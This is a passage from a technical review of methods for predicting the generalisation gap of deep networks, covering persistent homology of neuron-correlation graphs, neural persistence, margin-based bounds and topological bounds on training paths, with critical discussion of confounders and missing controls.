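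The results mean something different, though. In the ring of four, the two weak links between opposite neurons end the only loop of the Vietoris–Rips complex, but in persistent graph homology they count as two additional cycles. The correlations on the spanning tree are the values for components, and all the other correlations in the graph are the values for cycles. For 3,000 neurons, more than 99.9% of the correlations are cycle values, so the average over cycles is almost the same as the average over all pairs. Size also remains a problem, since a network with 300,000 neurons has 45 billion pairs.

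### Inputs as points, and graphs of weights

The same construction applies to the row cloud, using ordinary distances in activation space. *The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) draws this distinction for brains, separating the study of connections and correlations between neurons from the study of how a neural population represents stimuli. In the row cloud, a component is a group of inputs with similar activations. If the classes were tight and well separated, many components would die early as inputs within each class merged, and a few would die late as the classes merged.

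The toy table's rows and columns give different persistence diagrams. The four rows form a chain from Cat A through Cat B and Dog A to Dog B, with steps of 2.45, so three components die at 2.45. The three columns give a single death, at 0.55, when neuron 3 joins the other two.

Rescaling one neuron can change only the row diagram. Rotating the activation space preserves all distances between inputs, so it can change only the column diagram. For example, any layer's axes can be rotated to its principal components, along which the activations are uncorrelated. Every distance in the functional graph is then 1, so all the connected components merge at once and there are no loops. The functional graph therefore describes how a layer divides its information among individual neurons, which the row cloud does not record.

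A third kind of diagram uses the network's weights and needs no inputs. Rieck and colleagues introduced a measure of this kind, neural persistence, in 2018. Its graph also has neurons as nodes, but the edges are the network's connections, usually added strongest first. In a plain layered network, connections run only between adjacent layers, so there are no triangles to fill a loop, and only the components have informative deaths. Two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming weights always have the same activation, so they are at distance 0 in the functional graph, but the weight graph has no edge between them.

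## How well persistent homology predicts the generalisation gap

The first hints that the functional graph could help predict generalisation came from following single networks through training. In *What does it mean to learn in deep networks?*, Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2019) joined two neurons whenever their correlation exceeded a threshold, then counted the loops. A high threshold leaves few edges and so few loops, while a low one adds so many triangles that they fill in most loops, so the count peaks in between. A Betti curve plots this count against the graph's density, the share of possible edges it contains.

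As VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, the peak moved towards sparser graphs, so loops formed with fewer edges. The peak reached the sparsest graphs at epoch 80 (an epoch is one pass through the training images), then moved back a little. Test accuracy also fell slightly after epoch 80, while training accuracy kept rising.

Corneanu and colleagues turned this into a rule for stopping training without a validation set. Training stops once the peak moves back by more than a small tolerance. In their illustration, the correlation threshold at the peak was below 0.5 at epoch 4 and 0.738 at epoch 8, then fell to 0.735 at epoch 20, 0.732 at epoch 30, 0.721 at epoch 40 and 0.702 at epoch 50. (They label these values densities, but a density would move in the opposite direction.) The decline starts so slowly that the stopping point depends heavily on the tolerance, and the obvious way to choose the tolerance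 is with validation data. The evidence is also weak, because it consists of a turning point that coincides with a slight drop in accuracy in one or two networks.

### Lifetimes and midlives of loops

A year later, much the same team tried to predict the gap itself. Corneanu, Madadi and colleagues (2020), in *Computing the Testing Error without a Testing Set*, summarised each network by the mean lifetime $\bar\ell$ and mean midlife $\bar m$ of its loops, and fitted

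$$\hat g = c_1 \bar\ell + c_2 \bar m + c_3.$$

Subtracting the predicted gap from the training accuracy gives a predicted test accuracy. Treating each convolutional filter as one node, with the filter's average output over the image as its value, avoided the need to sample neurons. A layer of 64 filters then has 64 nodes instead of 65,536, but averaging discards where in the image a filter responded. Computing the summaries for VGG16 took just over five minutes on one processor.

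The networks covered six architectures and learned to recognise objects in four datasets: SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. Smaller experiments covered facial movements and semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel of an image. To produce a range of gaps, Corneanu and colleagues varied the learning rate and trained on all, half or 30% of the training data. They kept only networks that scored above 50%.

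Networks with smaller gaps had longer-lived loops that formed at shorter distances. The average correlation with the gap was −0.76 for lifetime and 0.82 for midlife. (The paper requires all three regression coefficients to be positive. This must be a mistake, because a regression on lifetime alone needs a negative coefficient to fit a negative correlation.) The average error in predicted test performance was 8.45 points for object recognition, 5.52 for facial movements and 4.60 for segmentation. For facial movements, midlife alone predicted slightly better than lifetime and midlife together.

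Corneanu and colleagues claim that their predictions are as accurate as measuring the error on a labelled test set. For object recognition, this is true only if the test set is very small. If a network's true accuracy is 70%, about 20 labelled images give an average error of 8.45 points. The predictions were most accurate for ResNet-18, with an average error of 4.92 points, which corresponds to about 55 images. In *Persistent Homology Captures the Generalization of Neural Networks Without A Validation Set* (2021), Gutiérrez-Fandiño, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also object that the error is too high for practical use and that fitting the regression requires test data. Test data also influenced the training, because the learning rate fell whenever test performance stopped changing.

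The errors above come from predicting each network's generalisation gap using all the other networks with the same architecture, including those trained on the same dataset, often on largely the same images. Corneanu and colleagues also report a harder test for four of the architectures, in which they left out a whole dataset and predicted the gaps of the networks trained on it. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

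| Architecture | One network left out | One dataset left out (mean of four) | Worst dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 7.6 | 8.4 | 10.9 |
| Four convolutional layers | 9.5 | 15.1 | 22.5 |
| VGG16 | 6.9 | 10.5 | 13.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 11.1 |

The average error rises from 7.2 to 10.5 points when one dataset is left out of the fit. A large error is unsurprising, because each regression has three unknowns and only three datasets remain to fit them on. The increase also suggests that part of the original accuracy came from differences between the datasets. Networks trained on CIFAR-100 tend to have larger gaps than networks trained on SVHN, whatever their topology, so a summary that differs between datasets will correlate with the gap for that reason alone. Corneanu and colleagues give no baseline, such as predicting the average gap of the other networks trained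 on the same dataset.

*Leveraging The Topological Consistencies of Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) fits a LASSO regression to networks trained on some tasks, then predicts test performance or the generalisation gap on a new task, which is harder than predicting on the same tasks. LASSO penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to zero, which helps when there are many topological features and few networks. The method uses only networks whose training accuracy exceeds a threshold. This limits confounding from differences in training accuracy, but the tasks can still differ in difficulty.

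### Results on PGDL

Ballester and colleagues tested the approach on PGDL's two development tasks. Within each task, all networks share a dataset and have nearly the same training accuracy. They tried eleven combinations of persistence summaries, computing each from components, from loops and from both, which gave 33 candidates per task.

The best predictors were the means and standard deviations of births and deaths. On Task 1, these statistics and their squares reached a held-out $R^2$ of 0.56 when both components and loops were included. Using only loops lowered this to 0.43, and also dropping the squares lowered it to 0.37. On Task 2, the four statistics for loops reached 0.93 without squares. Ballester and colleagues compared these results with linear regressions on the measures of the competition's three winning teams. The table's last two rows give Mouton's hidden-margin regressions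 on the same networks.

| Predictor | Task 1, $R^2$ | Task 2, $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Natekar and Sharma: compactness of classes | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| Always Generalize: robustness to altered images | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| BrAIn: graphs of each layer's activations | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Best persistence summaries | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Hidden margins, five statistics per layer | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Hidden margins, two statistics per layer | 0.93 | 0.93 |

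The persistence summaries come second on each task, behind a different team each time. Ballester and colleagues compared each difference in $R^2$ with its variation over their five random splits to check whether the difference could be due to chance.

On Task 1, the topological model was significantly better than Natekar and Sharma's measure (p < 0.01), significantly worse than Always Generalize's (p = 0.01), and not significantly different from BrAIn's (p = 0.23). On Task 2, it was significantly better than the measures of Always Generalize (p < 0.01) and BrAIn (p = 0.01), and not significantly different from Natekar and Sharma's (p = 0.19).

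These results come from a different topological model on each task. On Task 2, the model that did best on Task 1 was not significantly different from any of the three winners. The model that did best on Task 2 reached only 0.37 on Task 1, less than BrAIn's 0.45. Picking the best of 33 models on each task makes the scores somewhat optimistic, because someone with a new collection of networks would have to choose a model beforehand. The winning teams had a similar advantage, since Tasks 1 and 2 were public while they developed their measures. But each of their measures is a single number, while the topological model for Task 1 has twelve informative statistics.

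### Comparison with margins

Hidden margins predict the gap far better than persistence summaries on Task 1, leaving 6% of the variation unexplained compared with 44%. If the accuracies of the Task 1 networks were evenly spread over their range, the typical error would be about 1.4 percentage points for hidden margins and 3.7 for persistence summaries.

The scores are not strictly comparable because the cross-validation differed. On Task 1, Mouton fitted each margin regression on 64 networks, while Ballester and colleagues fitted theirs on 48. Having fewer networks is unlikely to explain much of the difference in scores, because the two regressions have a similar number of unknowns (11 for the margins and 13 for the persistence summaries).

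On Task 2, the two methods are about equally good, and the difference in how they were cross-validated could easily reverse their order. The margin regression with five statistics per layer has 16 parameters to fit, compared with five for the topological model, and would probably predict less accurately if it were fitted on only 27 networks, as the topological model was.

Ballester and colleagues made this comparison only on these two tasks and did not test persistence summaries on the later PGDL tasks, where margin regressions had mixed results. They also report no CMI scores or rank correlations, so their results show how well a fitted regression predicts the gap but not how well a topological summary ranks networks when the hyperparameters are fixed.

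### Why simple averages work best

Summaries such as persistence entropy and the ten longest lifetimes, which emphasise long-lived features, predicted the gap less well on PGDL than means and standard deviations did. Ballester and colleagues conclude that short-lived features carry useful information.

One likely reason is that a loop's lifetime does not depend on where the loop lies in the diagram. A loop that lasts from 0.1 to 0.3 has the same lifetime as one that lasts from 0.6 to 0.8. Neighbouring neurons in the first loop have correlations of at least 0.9, while those in the second may have correlations as low as 0.4. Mean births and deaths distinguish the two loops, but entropy and the ten longest lifetimes do not. If the general strength of the correlations predicts the gap, summaries that discard it should give worse predictions.

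Averages are also less sensitive to which neurons are in the sample. Removing a single neuron can destroy the longest-lived loop or create a new one, but it usually has little effect on an average over many loops. For components, the ten longest lifetimes are the ten weakest of the 2,999 links in a spanning tree, so they carry little information about a typical neuron.

The polynomial summary performed poorly even though it uses each feature's position. Ballester and colleagues suggest that ten coefficients do not describe the average position and spread accurately enough. The coefficients also depend on the number of features in the diagram, which can vary between samples.

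The mean lifetimes and midlives in the 2020 study contain the same information as mean births and deaths. The best models on PGDL therefore mainly add the standard deviations, a simple measure of how much the correlations vary.

### Weak correlations as an explanation

Ballester and colleagues expect networks with a small gap to have late deaths with little spread, because weakly correlated neurons should have learned more distinct features. Earlier findings don't fit this neatly. Among the networks studied in 2020, those with small gaps had loops with earlier midlives and longer lifetimes. Birth is the midlife minus half the lifetime, so these loops were born earlier, which means the neurons around them correlated more strongly with their neighbours. Death is the midlife plus half the lifetime, so the loops died later only if lifetimes rose by more than twice as much as midlives fell. The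 networks studied in 2019 also formed loops at stronger correlations as they learned. Both findings are compatible with groups of neurons that correlate strongly with their neighbours and weakly across the ring, but they don't support the simpler claim that weaker correlations are better throughout.

It is hard to establish whether later average deaths go with larger or smaller generalisation gaps. Across all the networks in PGDL's Task 2, later average deaths tend to go with larger gaps, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. But when the summaries are plotted against the gap, the networks form distinct clusters with six, nine and twelve convolutional layers, and within each cluster later average deaths go with smaller gaps.

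A small made-up example shows how this can happen.

| Network | Depth | Average death | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First depth | 0.50 | 12 |
| B | First depth | 0.60 | 10 |
| C | Second depth | 0.20 | 6 |
| D | Second depth | 0.30 | 4 |

Among networks of the same depth, an average death 0.1 higher goes with a gap two points smaller. But in a line fitted to all four networks, the gap grows by 1.6 points for every 0.1 increase. This is because depth changes both the average death and the gap, and its effect outweighs the trend within each depth.

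The clusters may also explain the high $R^2$ on Task 2. Ballester and colleagues acknowledge that depth strongly influences the gap. If a combination of births and deaths identifies a network's depth, a regression can predict much of the gap from depth alone. The networks in Task 1 form two clusters, those with one block of convolutional layers and those with three. If the clusters have different trends, they would look like a curve when pooled, which may be why adding squared terms helped there. Ballester and colleagues interpret this improvement as a sign that the relationship is nonlinear, but on Task 2 adding squared terms to the best model lowered $R^2$ from 0.93 to 0.92.

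To address the problem of depth, they report that among networks of the same depth, higher average deaths and smaller standard deviations consistently go with better performance. This is the most persuasive evidence for their explanation, since differences in depth cannot produce that trend. But they support it only with plots, without an $R^2$ or correlation for each depth, and the other settings still vary at each depth. Dropout, which only some of the networks in each task use, is a plausible confounder. It stops neurons from relying too heavily on one another during training, so it may weaken their correlations and separately reduce the gap.

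In a follow-up that comes closer to a causal test, three members of the team added a training penalty that weakens the strongest correlations between neurons while keeping some redundancy. Ballester and colleagues report that the penalty reduced the gap more than several common regularisers did, which supports the idea that strong correlations can be harmful, at least beyond some point. However, a penalty can also shrink the gap by lowering training accuracy, as in DEMOGEN's most heavily regularised networks.

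### Controls that are missing

Even if weak correlations do improve generalisation, persistent homology may not be needed to detect them. The death of a component and the birth and death of a loop are each 1 minus the absolute correlation of one pair of neurons. For a loop's birth, the pair is joined by the link that completes the loop, and for its death, by the longest side of the triangle that fills it. Mean births and deaths are therefore averages over selected correlations, and simpler ways of selecting them might work just as well.

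The obvious control is to compute the mean, standard deviation and quartiles of all the absolute correlations in the same samples of 3,000 neurons. Each neuron's strongest correlation would be a closer match for the components. Neither control requires the slow search for triangles. If a regression on these numbers reached an $R^2$ of 0.56 on Task 1 and 0.93 on Task 2, the arrangement of correlations into loops would add nothing useful. Ballester and colleagues do not report such a regression. They do compare loops with components, and on Task 1 the best model needed both.

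A regression on depth, width, dropout, weight decay and batch size would show how much one could predict without looking at the activations. Adding the persistence summaries would then show whether they improve $R^2$. Another way to test the reply about fixed depth would be to fit a separate regression at each depth. Task 1 has 48 networks per depth, but Task 2 has only 18, which is enough for a model with four statistics but hardly enough for one with twelve.

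Ballester and colleagues call for tests on other kinds of networks and tasks. They also question whether Pearson correlation is the best way to compare neurons. A measure based on the ranks of the activations would detect relationships that are consistently increasing but not linear.

### Neural persistence and the variance of weights

Research on graphs of weights has included the kind of control that research on functional graphs lacks. *Neural Persistence* (Rieck et al., 2019) computes neural persistence one layer at a time. It divides the absolute weights by the largest, so that they lie between 0 and 1, and adds the connections from strongest to weakest. All neurons are present from the start, at a scale of 1. When a connection of strength $w$ merges two components, one of them ends with a lifetime of $1 - w$. Neural persistence combines these lifetimes into one number.

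In a layer with two inputs and two outputs, the first input might have weights of 1 and 0.5 to the two outputs, and the second weights of 0.25 and 0.1. The first three connections merge components, with lifetimes of 0, 0.5 and 0.75. The fourth closes a loop and adds no lifetime. If all four weights were equally large, every lifetime would be zero.

Rieck and colleagues report that neural persistence reflects the benefits of dropout and batch normalisation. They also used it to decide when to stop training, which shortened training and gave accuracy comparable to stopping by validation loss. These results do not show that neural persistence can predict which of two trained networks has the smaller generalisation gap.

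*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (2023) finds that neural persistence depends largely on two simpler properties, the variance of the weights and how concentrated the large weights are. In the example, lifetimes grow as the other weights fall further below the largest, which suggests why variance matters. Concentration matters because strong connections that meet at one neuron each merge a new component, while strong connections among the same few neurons mostly close loops.

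The later layers of deep networks have no relevant spatial structure, so neural persistence provides little information beyond the variance of the weights, which takes much less computation. The measure is more informative for linear classifiers, where the concentration of large weights differs between datasets. The paper proposes deep graph persistence, an extension meant to address these problems.

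The critique does not apply directly to functional graphs, because they are built from correlations rather than weights. But it shows that a topological measure can work for reasons that have little to do with topology, and that discovering this requires testing a simpler statistic.

### Topology as a monitor of training

Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues also built their diagrams from weights, but they measured how the diagrams changed during training. They treated the network as a directed graph, computed its persistence diagram after every training step, and measured the distance between consecutive diagrams. They then added up these distances and compared the running total with validation accuracy. (Other work applies persistent homology to the path that the weights trace out during training, mainly to derive bounds on the gap.)

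The experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Reuters news articles. For the two CIFAR datasets, they also tested fully connected layers on top of pre-trained convolutional layers with fixed weights. The table gives the average correlation between the running total and validation accuracy.

| Data and network | Correlation |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100, fully connected | 0.84 |
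| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 0.82 |
| Reuters | 0.62 |
| CIFAR-100, with convolutional layers | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, with convolutional layers | 0.42 |

Gutiérrez-Fandiño and colleagues write that all six averages are above 0.8, but only three are. They attribute the lower correlations for networks with convolutional layers to learning during pre-training, which the method does not capture. That explanation can't account for the Reuters result. Their table also lists identical values for two measures of the distance between diagrams, although they describe one as giving clearer results, so at least one column was probably copied by mistake.

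Even the higher correlations are less impressive than they look. A running total of distances can only rise, and it levels off as the weights settle. Validation accuracy usually follows the same pattern, and two unrelated curves of this shape can correlate strongly. For example, if one curve closes 20% of its remaining distance to a ceiling at each step and another closes 50%, their correlation over 20 steps is 0.88.

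A network can also settle down without generalising. If it were trained on random labels, it would eventually stop changing and its running total would level off, but its validation accuracy would stay near chance. A control with random labels would test this, and the distance that the weights move at each step would be a natural baseline. The researchers did run a control in which they changed the order of the training examples. This hardly affected the curves, which shows that the measure is repeatable. In some of the experiments with different learning rates, the diagrams stopped changing before validation accuracy did, so stopping training at that point would have been too early.

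The method also needs a lot of time and memory. It keeps every neuron and connection, and even with small networks, the experiments took about seven days on a machine with 1.5 terabytes of memory.

*Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) proposes a stopping rule based on how the persistent homology of the functional graph, which is built from activations, changes during training. Like the 2019 rule, it uses no validation data. Stopping when the training loss levels off also uses none, so it is a useful baseline for any topological rule.

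## What has been proved about margins, topology and generalisation

Margins and persistence summaries predict the generalisation gap on some collections of networks, but those experiments do not guarantee that they will do so on the next one. A generalisation bound is a guarantee. With high probability over the random choice of training set, every network of a given kind satisfies

$$\text{test error} \le \text{training error} + \text{complexity term}.$$

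Here the test error is the expected error on new inputs from the same source. The statement covers all the networks at once, so it still holds for whichever one training produces.

A bound limits the gap from above but need not predict it. If two networks have gaps of 10 and 20 points, bounds of 90 and 80 points are both correct but rank the networks in the wrong order. Conversely, a measure equal to a thousandth of the gap would rank networks perfectly without being an upper bound on it. Jiang and colleagues tested many measures derived from bounds in their 2019 study, and some were surprisingly poor predictors. Theorists call a bound vacuous if the error it allows is at least as high as that of random guessing.

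### The output-margin bound

The best-known margin bound for deep networks comes from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. It uses the output margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over $n$ training examples, every network and every threshold $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

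$$\Pr[\text{error}] \le \hat R_\gamma + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\, R_A}{\gamma\, n}\ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The first term, $\hat R_\gamma$, is at most the share of training examples with an output margin of $\gamma$ or less. Raising $\gamma$ increases this term and shrinks the next one. $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the inputs, so if every input has length $b$, then $\|X\|_2/n$ is $b/\sqrt n$. $W$ is the largest layer width, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $R_A$ is the network's spectral complexity:

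$$R_A = \Big(\prod_i \rho_i s_i\Big)\Big(\sum_i (r_i/s_i)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$'s weights, the largest factor by which they can stretch a vector, and $\rho_i$ is the corresponding factor for the activation function (1 for ReLU). The product of these factors over all layers limits how fast the scores can change with the input. The term $r_i$ is the distance between the layer's weights and a reference matrix chosen before training. It equals the sum of the lengths of the neurons' incoming weight vectors after the reference matrix is subtracted.

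For example, a single layer that copies 1,000 inputs to 1,000 outputs has a spectral norm of 1, but the lengths of its incoming weight vectors sum to 1,000, so $R_A$ is 1,000 when the reference matrix is zero. With 50,000 training inputs of length 1 and output margins of 1, the main term is $1000/\sqrt{50000}$, or about 4.5, before constants and logarithms. This exceeds 1, the largest possible error rate. If the reference matrix is the identity, $R_A$ is zero, which is why Bartlett and colleagues suggest identity matrices for residual networks.

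The margins must be divided by $R_A$. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 makes every output margin ten times as large without changing any prediction, so a bound based on raw margins could be made arbitrarily small, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes. With zero reference matrices, $R_A$ also grows tenfold, so the ratio stays the same.

Bartlett and colleagues tested normalised margins on AlexNet, a convolutional classifier, with all regularisation removed. On CIFAR-10, raw margins were similar for networks trained on true and random labels, but normalised margins were clearly smaller for random labels. Normalised margins were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, and dividing by the margins removed this growth.

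These comparisons are between very different learning problems. Ranking networks trained on the same data is harder, and the normalisation does not help there. *Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (Chuang, Mroueh and colleagues, 2021) reports that the normalisation lowered the output margin's CMI score on six of PGDL's eight tasks and reduced the average from 5.3 to 2.4.

The product of spectral norms also grows quickly with depth. Twenty layers, each with a spectral norm of 2, give a factor of about a million. Bartlett and colleagues prove that this is partly unavoidable, because the capacity of ReLU networks to fit random labels grows in proportion to the limit on the product. A better bound has to use more information about the network, such as its behaviour on the training examples.

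### A margin over all layers at once

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, use such information by disturbing every layer at the same time. If layer $i$ computes $f_i$, its disturbed output is

$$h_i = f_i(h_{i-1}) + \delta_i\,\|h_{i-1}\|,$$

where $h_0$ is the input $x$. The all-layer margin $m(x)$ is the smallest total disturbance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^2}$, that makes the network misclassify $x$. It is zero if the network already does. For a linear classifier with two classes and inputs of length 1, it equals the output margin.

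If a network has 100% training accuracy, then up to constant factors and a small extra term,

$$\text{test error} \lesssim \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n \frac{1}{m(x_j)^2}}\;\log^2 n,$$

where $C_i$ measures the complexity of layer $i$, typically through the size of its weights.

The layers' complexities add up instead of multiplying because the proof can approximate each layer separately when it covers all possible networks with a finite list of approximations, which is how it measures complexity. A small change in an early layer can grow at every later layer, so it may have a huge effect on the output margin. But a disturbance $\delta_i$ at the same layer can cancel the change before it spreads, so the all-layer margin changes by no more than the size of the change in the layers.

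This gives a theoretical reason to look at hidden layers, but it does not give a bound in terms of the hidden margins that Jiang and colleagues measured on DEMOGEN. The all-layer margin allows disturbances to a single layer, so it is at most the hidden margin at any layer divided by the length of the previous layer's activation vector. A small hidden margin at one layer therefore means a small all-layer margin, but large hidden margins at every layer do not guarantee a large one, since small disturbances at several layers may together cause a misclassification.

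The bound also depends mainly on the smallest margins. If 99 images have an all-layer margin of 1 and one has a margin of 0.1, that one image raises the bound by 41%. In contrast, Mouton's regressions on PGDL worked best with the upper end of the margin distribution.

Wei and Ma expect the exact all-layer margin to be hard to compute. For networks with smooth activation functions, they derive a lower bound on it from the output margin, the lengths of the activation vectors and the sensitivity of each layer to earlier ones. They also trained networks to enlarge the margin, by finding disturbances that raise the loss and updating the weights to reduce the loss under those disturbances. They did not test whether the margin ranks networks by generalisation gap.

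For one wide residual network, this lowered the error on CIFAR-10 from 4.15% to 3.42%, and from 9.43% to 6.72% when 20% of the training labels were random. On CIFAR-100 without data augmentation, the error fell from 31.94% to 26.09%. Each figure is the best validation error in a single run. The gains are largest where data is scarce or badly labelled, as they were with the margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues. Dropout, which also disturbs hidden layers, did not help as much.

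### Comparing two samples of a class

Chuang and colleagues' bound depends directly on the activation vectors, through their $k$-variance. To define this, we draw two random samples of $k$ vectors from one class and pair each vector in the first with a different one in the second to minimise the average distance within pairs. The $k$-variance is the expected value of this minimum. If the samples are {0, 10} and {1, 9}, the best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 10 with 9, for an average distance of 1. A class with two tight clumps can thus have a low $k$-variance despite a large ordinary variance.

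The link to generalisation is short. If a function changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, its average over one sample differs from its average over the other by at most $L$ times the average pair distance. A class whose samples are close together therefore leaves little room for the classifier to behave differently on training and test data. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{test error} \le \hat R_\gamma + \mathbb{E}_c\!\left[\frac{L_c\,V_c}{\gamma}\right] + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

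Here $V_c$ is the $k$-variance of class $c$, with $k$ equal to the number of training examples in that class, and $L_c$ is the fastest rate at which the output margin can change with the activations. The average is over classes.

The bound also supports the idea that low-dimensional classes generalise better. In $d$ dimensions, for $d$ above 2, the $k$-variance is guaranteed to fall at least as fast as a constant times $k^{-1/d}$. Halving it may take 8 times as many examples in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten.

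The theorem differs from practice in two ways. First, the proof treats the layers that produce the activations as fixed, but training fits them to the same images used to measure the $k$-variance. The training images of a class may therefore look more compact than new images of that class. Second, finding $L_c$ exactly is NP-hard for ReLU networks. A valid upper limit from spectral norms predicted generalisation poorly, so Chuang and colleagues used the steepest gradient found on the training images, which is only a lower limit. For hidden margins, they set $L_c$ to 1. The scores below are therefore for measures inspired by the bound rather than the bound itself.

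The table gives CMI scores on PGDL for the median margin at the first layer and at a deep layer (the eighth convolutional layer, or the last if there are fewer than eight). The hidden-layer margins are first-order estimates.

| Margin and normalisation | Layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output, $k$-variance | First | 5.3 | 26.8 | 37.0 | 16.9 | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 15.8 |
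| Output, $k$-variance | Deep | 30.4 | 26.8 | 6.1 | 15.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Hidden, $k$-variance | First | 18.0 | 44.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 21.2 |
| Hidden, $k$-variance | Deep | 40.9 | 45.6 | 6.5 | 15.8 | 1.1 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 8.1 |
| Hidden, total variance | First | 19.2 | 36.9 | 31.7 | 16.6 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 25.1 |
| Hidden, total variance | Deep | 38.2 | 41.5 | 6.6 | 16.7 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 10.1 |

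Chuang and colleagues report that their margins beat the baselines on six of the eight tasks, counting the best of their four versions on each task. With hidden margins at the first layer, $k$-variance beats the older total-variance normalisation on only two tasks, and the averages over all eight are almost equal (17.4 and 17.3). $k$-variance therefore has a better theoretical motivation than total variance but hardly predicts generalisation any better.

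They also combined their hidden margin with accuracy on blended images. The combined measure beat the competition winner on five tasks, one of them by 0.02. But it averaged 10.7 on the four final tasks, less than half the winner's 22.92.

### The dimension of the training path

The main theorems linking persistent homology to generalisation concern the weights. Each training step produces a new list of weights, which is a point in a space with one axis per weight, so the whole run traces a path. In *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021) bound the generalisation gap in terms of the path's dimension.

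They define dimension through the minimum spanning tree, whose edge lengths are the deaths of components in a persistence diagram. Let $E_\alpha$ be the sum of the edge lengths, each raised to the power $\alpha$. For $n$ points evenly spaced on a line of length 1, the tree has about $n$ edges of length $1/n$, so $E_1$ stays near 1 as $n$ grows. For $n$ points on a grid in a unit square, the edges have length $1/\sqrt n$, so $E_1$ grows like $\sqrt n$ while $E_2$ stays near 1. The persistent-homology dimension is the smallest $\alpha$ at which $E_\alpha$ stays bounded, which is 1 for the line and 2 for the square. In practice, if $E_1$ is measured to grow like $n^s$, the estimated dimension is $1/(1-s)$.

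For a path $\mathcal W$ and a large enough number $n$ of training examples, the bound is

$$\sup_{w \in \mathcal W} |\hat R(w) - R(w)| \le 2B\sqrt{\frac{(\dim \mathcal W + 1)\log^2(nL^2)}{n} + \frac{\log(7M/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\hat R$ and $R$ are the training and test loss. It requires the loss to be at most $B$ and to change by at most $L$ per unit of distance in weight space. The constant $M$ limits how strongly the path can depend on the training set.

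Birdal and colleagues estimated the dimension from the last 200 or 1,000 steps of training for several small networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Higher dimensions tended to go with larger generalisation gaps. For AlexNet on CIFAR-100, Kendall's $\tau$ between the two was 0.93, 0.36 and 0.73 at three batch sizes. Birdal and colleagues also tried Corneanu and colleagues' method based on correlated activations, but for many of their networks it was numerically unstable and gave degenerate diagrams.

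The theorem does not quite match the experiments, because a real training run takes finitely many steps and any finite set of points has dimension 0. Andreeva, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *Topological Generalization Bounds for Discrete-Time Stochastic Optimization Algorithms*, avoid the problem by using $E_\alpha$ itself. For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, every step of the path from a chosen starting point onwards has a gap of at most

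$$2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1+K E_\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{2B}{\sqrt n} + 3B\sqrt{\frac{I + \log(1/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad K = 2\left(\frac{2L\sqrt n}{B}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The loss must again be bounded, and $L$ now limits how fast the training losses change with the chosen distance between networks. One such distance is the share of training images that exactly one of the two networks classifies correctly, which gives $L = 1$. $I$ is the total mutual information between the training set and the path, and Andreeva and colleagues know of no way to compute it.

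The last term, which depends on $I$, may decide whether the bound is useful. With 50,000 training images, $B = L = 1$ and a spanning tree of total length 10, the first two terms allow a gap of only 4.7 points. A tree ten times as long would raise this to 5.2. But if $I$ were one unit per training image, the last term alone would allow a gap of 212 points.

The tree's length predicted generalisation well. Andreeva and colleagues took trained networks and trained them for another 5,000 steps at six learning rates and six batch sizes. The table gives the granulated Kendall coefficient, averaged over the two settings, using the distance just described.

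| Network and data | Dimension | Tree length $E_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| ViT transformer, CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Swin transformer, CIFAR-100 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| GraphSAGE, MNIST as graphs | −0.07 | 0.66 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST as graphs | 0.07 | 0.82 |

A second measure, positive magnitude, roughly counts the distinct points in the path at a chosen scale. Andreeva and colleagues prove a similar bound for it, and it predicted the generalisation gap about as well as the first measure.

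### Confounding by the learning rate

A higher learning rate directly lengthens the steps along the path, and smaller batches make them noisier. Path measures are therefore prone to the confounding that the CMI score tests for. Granulated coefficients do not rule out this confounding, because they compare networks that differ in these same settings.

Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization*, tested the dimension on a similar six-by-six grid, using both the ordinary distance between weights and a distance based on training losses. They compared it with the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which is known before training starts. These are the values of Kendall's $\tau$ between each measure and the gap.

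| Network and data | Dimension, ordinary distance | Dimension, loss-based | Learning rate / batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers, house prices | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Seven layers, MNIST | 0.61 | 0.71 | −0.90 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | −0.14 | −0.91 |

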